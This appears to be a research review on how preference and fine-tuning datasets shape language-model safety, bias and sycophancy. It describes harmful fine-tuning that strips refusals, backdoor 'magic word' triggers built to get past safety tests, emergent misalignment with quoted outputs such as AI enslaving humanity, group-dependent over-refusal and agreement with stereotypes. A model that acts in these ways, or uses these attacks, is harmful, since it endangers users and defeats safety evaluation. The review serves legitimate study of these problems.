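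Reversed votes affect leaderboards as well as training. When the team recalculated Arena's ratings with the 1,000 labels swapped, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A developer who wants to rank high on the original leaderboard has a reason to make a model refuse less, even if the model isn't trained on Arena votes.

### Mixing datasets that disagree

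Developers often combine several preference datasets, as Dong and colleagues did for the reward model that NEAT later used. Movva and colleagues warn that such mixtures can contain contradictory signals, and not only about refusals. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Arena and Reddit but less likely in HH-RLHF. Arena voters liked an informal tone, while annotators for PRISM, a dataset of conversations about controversial subjects, strongly disliked it.

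A reward model gives each response to a prompt one score, so it can't fit two groups that disagree about which response is better. Suppose a mixture contains 1,000 pairs from annotators who prefer the refusal 70% of the time and 3,000 from voters who prefer the harmful answer 80% of the time. The refusal wins 700 comparisons in the first group and 600 in the second, or 32.5% of the total. The best-fitting margin between the refusal and the harmful answer is $\log(0.325/0.675)$, or about −0.73, so the reward model scores the harmful answer higher, in line with the larger group.

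This assumes that the requests in the two datasets look alike. If they don't, a model can fit both sets of labels by refusing requests like those in one dataset and complying with requests like those in the other. It would then pass a safety test with prompts like those in the safety data but still give harmful answers to people who phrased their requests like Arena users. Movva and colleagues didn't compare models trained on separate and combined datasets, so it is unclear how often either outcome occurs.

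## What happens when a model is trained to imitate harmful text?

SFT on a harmful answer trains a model towards harm even more directly than a reversed preference pair does, because it includes no safer response. Although such an answer isn't a negative example, it is relevant to the claim of scarcity, because text that would be useful as a rejected response can do serious damage when a model is trained to imitate it.

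### Ten examples against years of safety work

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed how few harmful examples can undo a model's refusals. They fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers from Anthropic's red-teaming data. Both models had already been through extensive safety training. GPT-4 then graded the models' answers to 330 new requests for things that the companies' usage policies prohibit. The table shows the percentage of answers with the worst grade, 5 out of 5 for harmfulness.

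| Harmful training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Training on ten examples cost less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five gradient steps for Llama 2. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training had changed the models only superficially.

Fine-tuning can make a model more harmful even when the training text is harmless. In one experiment, the training data was ten harmless conversations in which the model calls itself an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and carries out requests such as writing something funny about cats. After this training, and with the same persona in the test prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the highest harmfulness rating up to 87.3% of the time and Llama 2 up to 72.1%. Ordinary instruction data had a smaller effect, but one pass through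 the Alpaca dataset still raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama 2's from 0.3% to 16.1%.

An automatic filter may miss harmful text, so an audit that relies on one may undercount it. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 21 of the 100 harmful answers in the largest training set, although GPT-4 gave all 100 the worst grade.

Adding refusals to the training data partly reversed the increase in harmful responses. Training on 100 harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 91.8%. The rate was 72.1% when the training data also included 10 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples, 26.4% with 50, and 23.0% with 100.

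### From insecure code to general malice

Qi and colleagues' models complied with harmful requests, but in 2025 Betley and colleagues reported a model that gave harmful answers to harmless questions. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. They called the result emergent misalignment, meaning bad behaviour across many topics that appears after fine-tuning on bad examples of one narrow kind.

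The journal version came out in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, *人工知能*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. A prompt for philosophical thoughts produced the answer that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity.

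The 20% figure comes from a small test of a model that was unusually prone to the effect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that Betley and colleagues' evaluation had eight questions, so even thousands of replies provide only eight independent items. He also cites a study by Dickson in which nine open models gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code, compared with 0.07% without it.

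Betley and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the answers contained secure code, and the broad misbehaviour didn't appear. In the other, the answers contained the same insecure code, but users requested it for an educational purpose. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the misbehaviour didn't arise in this control either, while Kaplan describes it as having "little effect".

The educational control is the clearest evidence that the amount of harmful text doesn't determine its effect. Both models learned to produce the same code, and only the request differed, which changed what the code implied about its author. Secretly adding a vulnerability to a customer's program is malicious, but giving a teacher vulnerable code for a lesson is helpful. The code was still the response to imitate, so the educational request didn't turn it into a negative example.

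### Why the behaviour spreads

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to advice on subjects such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to earn money.

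Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. Some of this difference may come from the grading, since models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the grader counted as incoherent instead of misaligned.

The team looked for an explanation with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Movva and colleagues used on preference data. The autoencoder described GPT-4o's activations as combinations of 2.1 million features. The researchers found the features that had become more active after training on wrong answers, then added each one to the original model's activations to test its effect. A "toxic persona" feature, which responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, had the strongest effect. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed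 their misbehaviour.

Wang and colleagues infer that a model learns to write as many kinds of character during pretraining, including villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad car advice, so strengthening the villain makes the training answers more probable and lowers the loss. But it also makes the model more likely to answer as a villain would on other subjects, such as robbing banks. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in previously well-behaved models.

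Kaplan prefers the explanation, which he credits to Giordani, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's existing safety training. Erosion can't fully explain emergent misalignment, because Wang and colleagues found about as much of it in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

The misalignment was easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the GPT-4o trained on insecure code on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and the same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Both datasets contained good answers to ordinary questions and no negative examples. The health data was less effective at stopping the model from writing insecure code, so training on good answers about another subject may remove the general misalignment but leave the specific harmful behavior.

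### How large a share it takes

To find out how much wrong data causes the effect, Wang and colleagues mixed correct and wrong answers in different proportions while keeping the dataset at 6,000 examples. Subtly wrong health advice caused mild misalignment when it made up 25% of the data, while insecure code had to make up 75%. In both cases, the toxic persona feature became more active at only 5%, where the tests found no misbehaviour. They warn against treating 25% as a safe limit, since attackers who plant examples in a dataset have changed models' behaviour with much smaller fractions.

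Kaplan ran a more detailed version with two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. He started from 6,000 medical questions with correct answers and replaced between 1% and 99% of the answers with subtly harmful ones. He trained every model for the same length of time, so only the share of harmful answers varied.

The main test described 30 situations, each worded six ways, in which the model could gain more resources, access or autonomy than its task required. An answer counted as aligned only if the model declined. Kaplan compared each model with one fine-tuned entirely on correct answers, rather than with the original model, because even that fine-tuning had side effects. For example, it lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

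Kaplan tested Qwen with its ability to reason at length before answering switched on and off. The first three results columns show the percentage-point change in aligned answers, and the last two show how often Qwen gave harmful answers to new medical questions.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
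|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, Qwen seems to resist the harmful data until it makes up nearly all of the training set. With reasoning off, the same model gets steadily worse as the share of harmful data rises, though the drop is within the margin of error at 25% and exceeds it only at 50%. Testing only with reasoning on would have greatly overestimated how much harmful data it takes to make the model worse.

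A little reasoning hid most of the change. When Kaplan let the model trained on 75% harmful answers write up to 256 tokens of reasoning, the drop in aligned answers shrank from 21 points to 5. One possible reason is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without it. Another is that reasoning gives the model's earlier safety training more influence over the answer. Kaplan's experiments don't show which explanation is right, and larger models may behave differently.

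Kaplan's figures for Qwen without reasoning fit reasonably well with OpenAI's for health advice, where mild misalignment appeared at 25%. But the code result shows that the threshold depends heavily on the subject, and neither he nor OpenAI found a share that would be safe for every dataset. Kaplan found no change at shares of 1% to 7.5%, but he reports behaviour at those shares only with reasoning on, which hides the misalignment.

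He also tested whether harmful answers can affect a model that hasn't been trained on them. He put 100 harmful medical exchanges into the prompt of the original Qwen, written as if Qwen had given the answers itself. With reasoning on, its answers to the main test scored within one point of those it gave after 100 correct exchanges, and it gave no harmful medical advice. However, it ran out of tokens before answering 46 of the 240 medical questions, so the harmful exchanges had some effect.

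### Share or number?

When the size of a dataset is fixed, the share and the number of harmful examples rise together, so neither of these experiments shows which matters more. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that the share does. When every training example was harmful, increasing the number from 10 to 100 barely changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness. Adding an equal number of refusals to the 100 harmful examples halved the share, and the rate of the most harmful answers fell by three quarters. But refusals also teach a model to refuse, so the fall can't be attributed to the lower share alone.

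Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, varied the share and the number separately, using ordinary examples such as mathematics and code as the filler. They measured the effect in the models' weights instead of their behaviour. Fine-tuning changes each weight by some amount, and the full list of changes can be treated as a vector. The team averaged the vectors of models trained only on harmful answers to get a harmful reference, $\mu_C$. They built a harmless reference, $\mu_N$, from models trained on refusals or on ordinary tasks. For any other model, they looked for the combination of the two references that came closest to its own vector $\phi$:

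$$\phi \approx \gamma_C\,\mu_C + \gamma_N\,\mu_N, \qquad s_H = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C + \gamma_N}.$$

The coefficients $\gamma_C$ and $\gamma_N$ can't be negative. $s_H$ measures how far the change in weights leans towards the harmful reference. For example, if the best fit has $\gamma_C = 0.3$ and $\gamma_N = 0.9$, $s_H$ is 0.25.

The team trained models from four families on datasets of 50, 100 or 200 examples, with harmful shares from 0% to 100%. The harmful share alone predicted 92% to 97% of the variation in $s_H$, depending on the model, while the number of harmful examples alone predicted 61% to 76%.

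The experiment shows that the number of different harmful examples matters less than their share of the dataset, but it can't separate the effect of that share from the effect of the total amount of harmful training. Every model trained for 100 steps, whatever the size of its dataset, so a model with 50 examples went through each one four times as often as a model with 200. If half of the examples in each dataset were harmful, about half of each model's training was on harmful answers, so the share also determined how many times a model trained on a harmful answer, counting repeats.

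A trace in the weights is also different from harmful behaviour. In a separate test of 300 models, Bao and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often on models with a higher $s_H$, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.93. Those models had trained on harmful answers, refusals or ordinary tasks, so the test shows that $s_H$ is related to behaviour, but not that the share predicts behaviour better than the number does.

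In another control, they trained pairs of models on identical harmful requests, with harmful answers for one model and refusals for the other. As the proportion of harmful requests grew, $s_H$ rose for the models that learned to comply and generally fell for those that learned to refuse. Harmful requests in a dataset therefore don't raise $s_H$ by themselves.

### Confining harm to a marked context

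In the educational control, changing the request made insecure code much less damaging. A more general approach is to put a mark in front of every harmful example, so that the model learns to associate the harm with the mark.

Attackers already use marks in this way. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples with three "magic words" added to each request, along with 100 refusals of requests without them. The model's answers received the highest harmfulness rating for 4.2% of plain requests, but for 63.3% of the same requests with the magic words. This kind of attack, called a backdoor, is meant to get past safety tests. It also shows that a model trained on harmful answers can learn to give them mostly when a request contains the mark.

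Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used this as a defence. Before fine-tuning, they added an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then tested the model without that instruction. In their simplest experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would learn both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

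They then added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, and another contained answers that cheat at a task to get a high score. The third contained harmless but odd tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction almost eliminated the broad misalignment in all three.

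Tan and colleagues think it works by making the training answers less surprising. In SFT, the gradient on a target token's score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. For example, a token that begins a security flaw might have a probability of 0.01 under the usual prompt and 0.6 when the prompt asks for malicious code. $1 - p$ then falls from 0.99 to 0.40, so there is less pressure on the model's general character to change.

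The content of the instruction mattered. A prompt that described code with subtle errors prevented the broad misalignment, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention errors did not, and neither did a meaningless string of characters. The string's failure is a little surprising given Qi and colleagues' experiment with magic words, but their data also included refusals without the magic words, so telling the two contexts apart helped the model fit the data. In the inoculation experiment, every example carried the string, and the string did not make insecure code more likely before training.

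The method did not stop the model from writing insecure code once the instruction was removed, perhaps because the instruction described malice rather than bad code. A chatbot trained this way would be polite but still put vulnerabilities in its users' programs. Some system prompts could also bring back the broad misalignment. Tan and colleagues give one such prompt as "You write insecure code" in one place and "You write secure code" in another. The second would be much more worrying because an ordinary developer might use it. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, so the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

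They also found similar patterns in models trained on the educational version of the insecure code. They think the educational request accidentally worked as an inoculation.

Later work has found that choosing the instruction can be hard. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, argue that an instruction works better if it strongly brings out the bad behaviour before training, so developers can compare candidates without training a model on each one. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) tested instructions this way on datasets that cause emergent misalignment and found that they often failed to bring out the behaviour, possibly because the original model refused to follow them. The researchers tried ten rewordings and got the best result by telling the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". A well-behaved model may therefore be harder to inoculate,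 because it is less willing to act badly on request.

### Labels in pretraining

The same idea can be applied earlier, when a model first learns from web text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues studied conditional training, which works like conditional SFT but marks passages of web text, instead of responses, as acceptable or not. Tan and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such marks can improve alignment.

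The marks can't work better than the classifier that assigns them. Suppose 10% of passages are harmful, and the classifier catches 85% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. About 1.7% of the passages marked "acceptable" will be harmful. A model that learned the distribution of the marked data perfectly would produce harmful text 1.7% of the time when given the "acceptable" mark, compared with 10% if the data were unmarked.

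*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to make a small model less toxic, including two labelling methods by Prabhumoye and colleagues. MEDA adds a toxicity score to each training passage, while INST adds a sentence at the start that labels the passage as toxic or non-toxic. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, the model's toxicity score fell from 41.4 to 22.0 with MEDA and 19.0 with INST. It fell much less on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished sentences that tend to provoke toxic endings, from 31.2 to 28.3 with MEDA and 30.1 with INST.

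### When toxic text made toxicity easier to remove

Li and colleagues' main experiment used no labels. They pretrained copies of OLMo 1B on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for extreme content. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%. They expected toxic text to make the models more toxic at first, but also easier to correct.

They start from the fact that a model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept as the largest overlap between its direction $v_i$ and that of any other concept, $\max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$, where each direction has length 1. In a tiny artificial model, the entanglement of a rare concept fell sharply when they added more examples of it. If toxicity is rare in the training text, its direction may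 overlap with those of unrelated concepts, and pushing the model away from toxicity would then damage those concepts too.

As expected, simple classifiers using OLMo's activations were better at recognizing toxic text when the model's training data included 4chan text, although the average gain was only about one percentage point.

The team then tried several ways to reduce toxicity. One was steering, which shifts the activations of 30 of the model's attention heads away from the toxic direction while it generates text. The table compares the model trained without 4chan text to the one trained with 10%. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and the last column shows how well the model predicts ordinary web text (lower is better).

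| 4chan share | Correction after pretraining | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 0% | weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% | weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 0% | strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 0% | SFT | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 |
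| 10% | SFT | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| 0% | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without any correction, training on 4chan text made the model more toxic on both ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. With weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean model, and both lost similarly little general ability. The advantage was less clear with stronger steering. Strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the 4chan model did similar damage to ordinary prediction, and at those settings the 4chan model did better on ToxiGen but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts.

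The 4chan text barely helped SFT, but after DPO on UltraFeedback it lowered toxicity by 11 points on one test and 17 on the other. This difference is relevant to negative examples because DPO was the only one of these methods that used rejected responses. A model with a clearer concept of toxicity may learn more from comparisons between good and bad responses, even in a dataset with few openly harmful ones. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and their SFT and DPO runs used different data.

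Toxicity after steering was lowest with 10% 4chan text and rose again beyond that. The team chose the 10% model because it had done best on ToxiGen, so its ToxiGen scores are somewhat inflated. The models with 4chan text also trained on more text overall, because the team added it to the clean text instead of replacing some of it. All of these models have only a billion parameters, far fewer than the models people use as chatbots.

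Li and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts optimized to make them answer harmful requests. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. With only 200 prompts, this gap could easily be due to chance. Without steering, the attacks succeeded about 80% of the time on both models.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data made a model less likely to write toxic text but also worse at identifying it. A developer who removes such text may therefore get a model that is worse at judging whether other people's posts, or its own drafts, are toxic.

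Harmful text in pretraining may have another drawback, which Li and colleagues' tests wouldn't detect. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that matched the features behind emergent misalignment, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. A model that has read more of this text might be easier to steer away from toxicity, but it might also have learned more villainous characters that fine-tuning on a bad dataset could bring out. Li and colleagues corrected their models with good data and steering. They didn't fine-tune them on harmful answers, as Qi and colleagues did with theirs, to see which model would become harmful first.

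## How does dataset composition produce biased behaviour?

Most tests of harmful output use dangerous requests, so they can miss bias in a model's answers to ordinary requests. A model may repeat stereotypes, such as the claim that one ethnic group is lazy. It may treat groups unequally, for example by answering a question about older people but refusing the same question about Muslims. It may also favour the user's own opinion, which is called sycophancy, or the opinion of one political side.

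Stereotyping, unequal treatment and undue agreement with users require different data. An annotator can spot a stereotype in a single response and mark it as wrong. An annotator can detect unequal treatment only by comparing responses to similar prompts, because a refusal such as "I can't help with that" contains nothing offensive. Agreeing with a user is a fault only if the user is wrong, so the annotator has to check what the user said.

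### Refusals that depend on the group

In HH-RLHF, words such as "Muslim" are more common in the harmlessness prompts, while words such as "old" are more common in the requests for help. A model could therefore learn to refuse whenever a prompt names a particular group, as it might when a prompt contains the word "kill". Suppose 1,000 prompts contain the word "Muslim", and 800 of them are attempts to provoke the model. Guessing from that word alone that a prompt is a provocation would be correct 80% of the time, although only 26.5% of the dataset's prompts come from the harmlessness part.

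Chehbouni and colleagues looked for this effect by training GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B on three versions of HH-RLHF: the helpfulness part alone, the full dataset, and a version without any prompts that contained one of 50 identity terms. Each model had one epoch of SFT on the chosen responses and two epochs of DPO. The team chose old models that had not been through extensive safety training, so that any refusals they learned would come from HH-RLHF. The table shows how often each model refused XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts.

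| Model | Training data | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | helpfulness part | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 Large | full dataset | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 Large | no identity terms | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | helpfulness part | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | full dataset | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | no identity terms | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | helpfulness part | 0.1% | 1.0% |
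| OPT 2.7B | full dataset | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | no identity terms | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Training on the harmlessness part of the dataset taught all three models to refuse prompts. They refused unsafe prompts more often than safe ones, so they had learned to distinguish the two to some extent, but GPT-2 also refused a third of the safe prompts.

To compare groups, the team inserted each of the 50 identity terms into each of XSTest's 50 prompts about discrimination, producing 2,500 prompts. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 refused 92% of the safe prompts that named African Americans and 88% of those that named Hispanic people, but only 30% of those that used "young" and 20% of those that used "older". The sentences were otherwise the same, so the identity term must account for the gap.

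The refusal rates roughly follow how often the terms appear in each part of HH-RLHF, but word counts can't fully explain them. "American" is more common in the helpfulness part, yet that didn't prevent refusals for "African American". What people say about a group in the harmlessness prompts may matter as much as how often they name it.

Leaving out the identity terms lowered GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts for almost every group. This is better evidence than a correlation because the team changed the data and retrained the model. However, the filtered GPT-2 also refused fewer unsafe prompts, so some of the improvement may come from a general drop in refusals. A control that removed the same number of harmlessness prompts at random would have separated this general drop from the effect of the identity terms. For Pythia, the filter slightly raised the refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts.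 The team used the filtered dataset to test the cause and doesn't recommend it for training.

How the team counted refusals also affects the figures. They counted any response containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "i am a computer program". This includes confused replies like "I'm so sorry I don't understand what you were asking", which became common after training on the full dataset. It could also include a sympathetic answer that starts with "I'm sorry you were treated that way", and it would miss refusals with unusual wording. The 92% is therefore a rate of apologetic or evasive replies, only some of which are deliberate refusals, though an evasive reply still fails a user who wanted an answer.

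Small models may also rely more on single words than large ones, which can make better use of the rest of the sentence. But the problem doesn't seem to be confined to small models. Chehbouni and colleagues cite their earlier study of Llama 2, in which making the model safer reduced its helpfulness more for some demographic groups than for others. Meta's private data also shaped that model, so its behaviour is harder to trace to a dataset.

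### Accuracy that depends on the dialect

A model can also treat people unequally because of how they write. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many Black people speak in the United States and Canada. They used a set of rules to translate 1,843 response pairs from RewardBench, along with their prompts, from mainstream English into AAL. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The translation should preserve the meaning, so the response that was better in mainstream English should still be better in AAL.

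All 17 reward models picked the better response less often in AAL. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by as much as 7, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. Accuracy fell by 2 points for FsfairX, the reward model used for NEAT's scores, which could be due to chance. On the question about the PIN, one reward model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English but scored the answer "1234" higher in AAL. If a developer used that model for RLHF, it would reward leaking the PIN in AAL and penalize it in mainstream English, even though the human label for the pair was correct.

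Mire and colleagues suggest that reward models see too little AAL in training. They ran a dialect classifier on the public preference datasets used to train 13 of the models and found average AAL scores between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for texts by AAL speakers. But the small differences between the datasets don't explain which reward models did worst. A model from Ai2's Tülu 2.5 family trained on data scoring 0.07 lost 7 points, while another model trained on data scoring 0.06 lost only 1. They didn't retrain a reward model with more AAL, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

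The translation may have caused some of the drop. The rules also change spellings to match pronunciation, which produced phrases like "deh owner of deh device". AAL speakers rated the respelled text 4.7 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.0 for naturalness. A reward model might perform worse on any text with this many unusual spellings, and the study has no comparison with misspelled mainstream English.

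All 17 reward models scored the mainstream version of a RewardBench response higher than its AAL translation, but the results were less consistent for human writing. When the models scored 2,365 texts by AAL speakers, mostly tweets, and versions that people had rewritten in mainstream English, six scored the mainstream versions higher, nine scored the AAL originals higher, and two showed no clear difference. These texts had no prompts, and the models weren't trained to score text without one. The results don't show that reward models generally score AAL lower, and the evidence that they are less accurate on AAL comes only from translated text.

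Every reward model also preferred an answer in mainstream English when the prompt was in AAL. This may not be a fault. Mire and colleagues cite a study by Finch and colleagues in which AAL speakers found a chatbot that used AAL less desirable than one that used standard English. Lower accuracy on AAL is harder to defend, because it means less helpful and less safe answers to the same request. More negative examples in mainstream English may do little to fix this. A developer would need pairs of safe and unsafe answers in both dialects, with the safe answer marked as preferred in each.

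### Agreement with stereotypes

The evidence on stereotypes comes from *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025), which trained three Pythia models and Llama 7B on about 100,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. Each model went through SFT on the chosen responses, then either DPO or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The researchers asked each model whether it agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements about 24 demographic groups, such as a claim that members of a group are drug addicts.

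The share of statements to which the models answered "Yes" rose from under 40% before training to over 80% after PPO or DPO. The amount of toxic language in their other output hardly changed, so a developer who tested only for toxicity would have missed this change.

Most of the increase in agreement happened during SFT, when the models saw no rejected responses. Later training on comparisons with rejected responses did not bring it back down. This fits the view that a model picks up bias by imitation and that HH-RLHF's negative examples don't correct it, but the result has another possible explanation.

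Li and colleagues also gave the models 983 descriptions of immoral acts and asked whether each act was wrong. The share of "No" answers fell from 56.8% to 38.3% after PPO and to 40.3% after DPO, which they count as an improvement in ethics. But "Yes" was the right answer to every question in that test and the biased answer to every question about stereotypes. A model that said "Yes" more often would therefore do better on ethics and worse on stereotypes without any change in what it associates with each group. To rule this out, the stereotype test would need matching statements that deny each stereotype, since a model that agreed with both versions would be showing a tendency to say "Yes" rather than a bias against the group.

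The team's own explanation is similar. They suspect that the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF rewards agreement with the user, and that the models therefore learned to agree with stereotypes too. They did not test this by training on the helpfulness and harmlessness parts separately.

They did try to trace the change to individual training examples with influence functions, which estimate how the model would differ if one example counted for more. For a training example $z$ and a test example $z'$, the influence is

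$$I(z, z') = -\nabla_\theta L(z')^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

The two gradients are the directions in which each example's loss rises fastest. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and multiplying by its inverse corrects for how sharply that loss curves in each direction. A negative influence means giving $z$ more weight would lower the loss on $z'$. For the test examples, the team used each model's answers before and after a training stage, with the later answer as the target. They then rescaled the scores to lie between −1 and 1 and flipped the sign, so a positive score means the training example pushed the model towards its new behaviour.

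The exact matrix is too large to compute for a model with billions of parameters, so the team used an approximation. For stereotypes during SFT, the average score was 0.064 for Pythia 6.9B and 0.115 for Llama 7B. The typical example therefore pushed the model slightly towards more agreement, and many of the examples that did so presumably had nothing to do with stereotypes.

In one pair that the team picked out as harmful, a user asks whether blonde people are really dumb or whether that is a myth. One reply begins, "Some stereotypes are well-founded, others are not." The other says it depends on the situation. Neither reply is a clear example of a fair answer, so the annotator could not choose one. The estimated scores for such pairs mostly matched the team's expectations, but nobody removed the pairs and retrained the model, so the tracing is weaker evidence than Xiao and Aranguri's work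 on OLMo 2, which included that step.

### Agreement with the user

If preference data teaches models to agree, annotators should favour agreeable responses even when the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. The researchers kept 41,787 examples in which the user made at least one claim. They used a language model to assess whether each claim was valid and to rate each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. In a separate check of 299 responses, the model's labels for whether the agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

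The table compares the preferred response with the alternative. The gap is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last two columns give the gap for two kinds of claim.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
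| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Annotators favoured agreement, but often where the user was right. In HH-RLHF, this preference was more than four times as large for valid factual claims as for invalid moral ones. Chatbot Arena is more worrying, since its voters favoured agreement most strongly on invalid claims about morality or other people. However, when users made an invalid claim but seemed open to criticism, Arena voters slightly preferred the response that agreed less.

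Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these labels weaken the simple account in which human feedback teaches models to flatter. But training can amplify a weak preference in the labels. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable response won 1.43 times as often as it lost (35.5 divided by 24.9). Suppose two responses to a prompt are equally good, but one is more agreeable. If training reached the ideal solution for DPO, it would multiply the odds of the agreeable response over the other by $1.43^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value that both Chehbouni's and Li's teams used, that is a factor of about 35. For Community Alignment, it is about 2.7. Real training stops well short of this limit, and the calculation leaves out whether the user is right, but it shows why a small gap in the labels could lead to a large change in behaviour.

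The audit examined the labels without training a model on them, so it can't show how much sycophancy they cause. It also can't explain why agreement with stereotypes rose during SFT, because that rise depends on how agreeable the chosen responses are overall, not on whether they are more agreeable than the rejected ones.

Differences between the datasets may come from the annotators or from what users talked about. Language doesn't seem to explain Community Alignment's small gap, since the gap was only +0.7 in the English examples. Its annotators came from more countries, but they also had different instructions and saw different conversations, so recruiting more widely wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap in other datasets.

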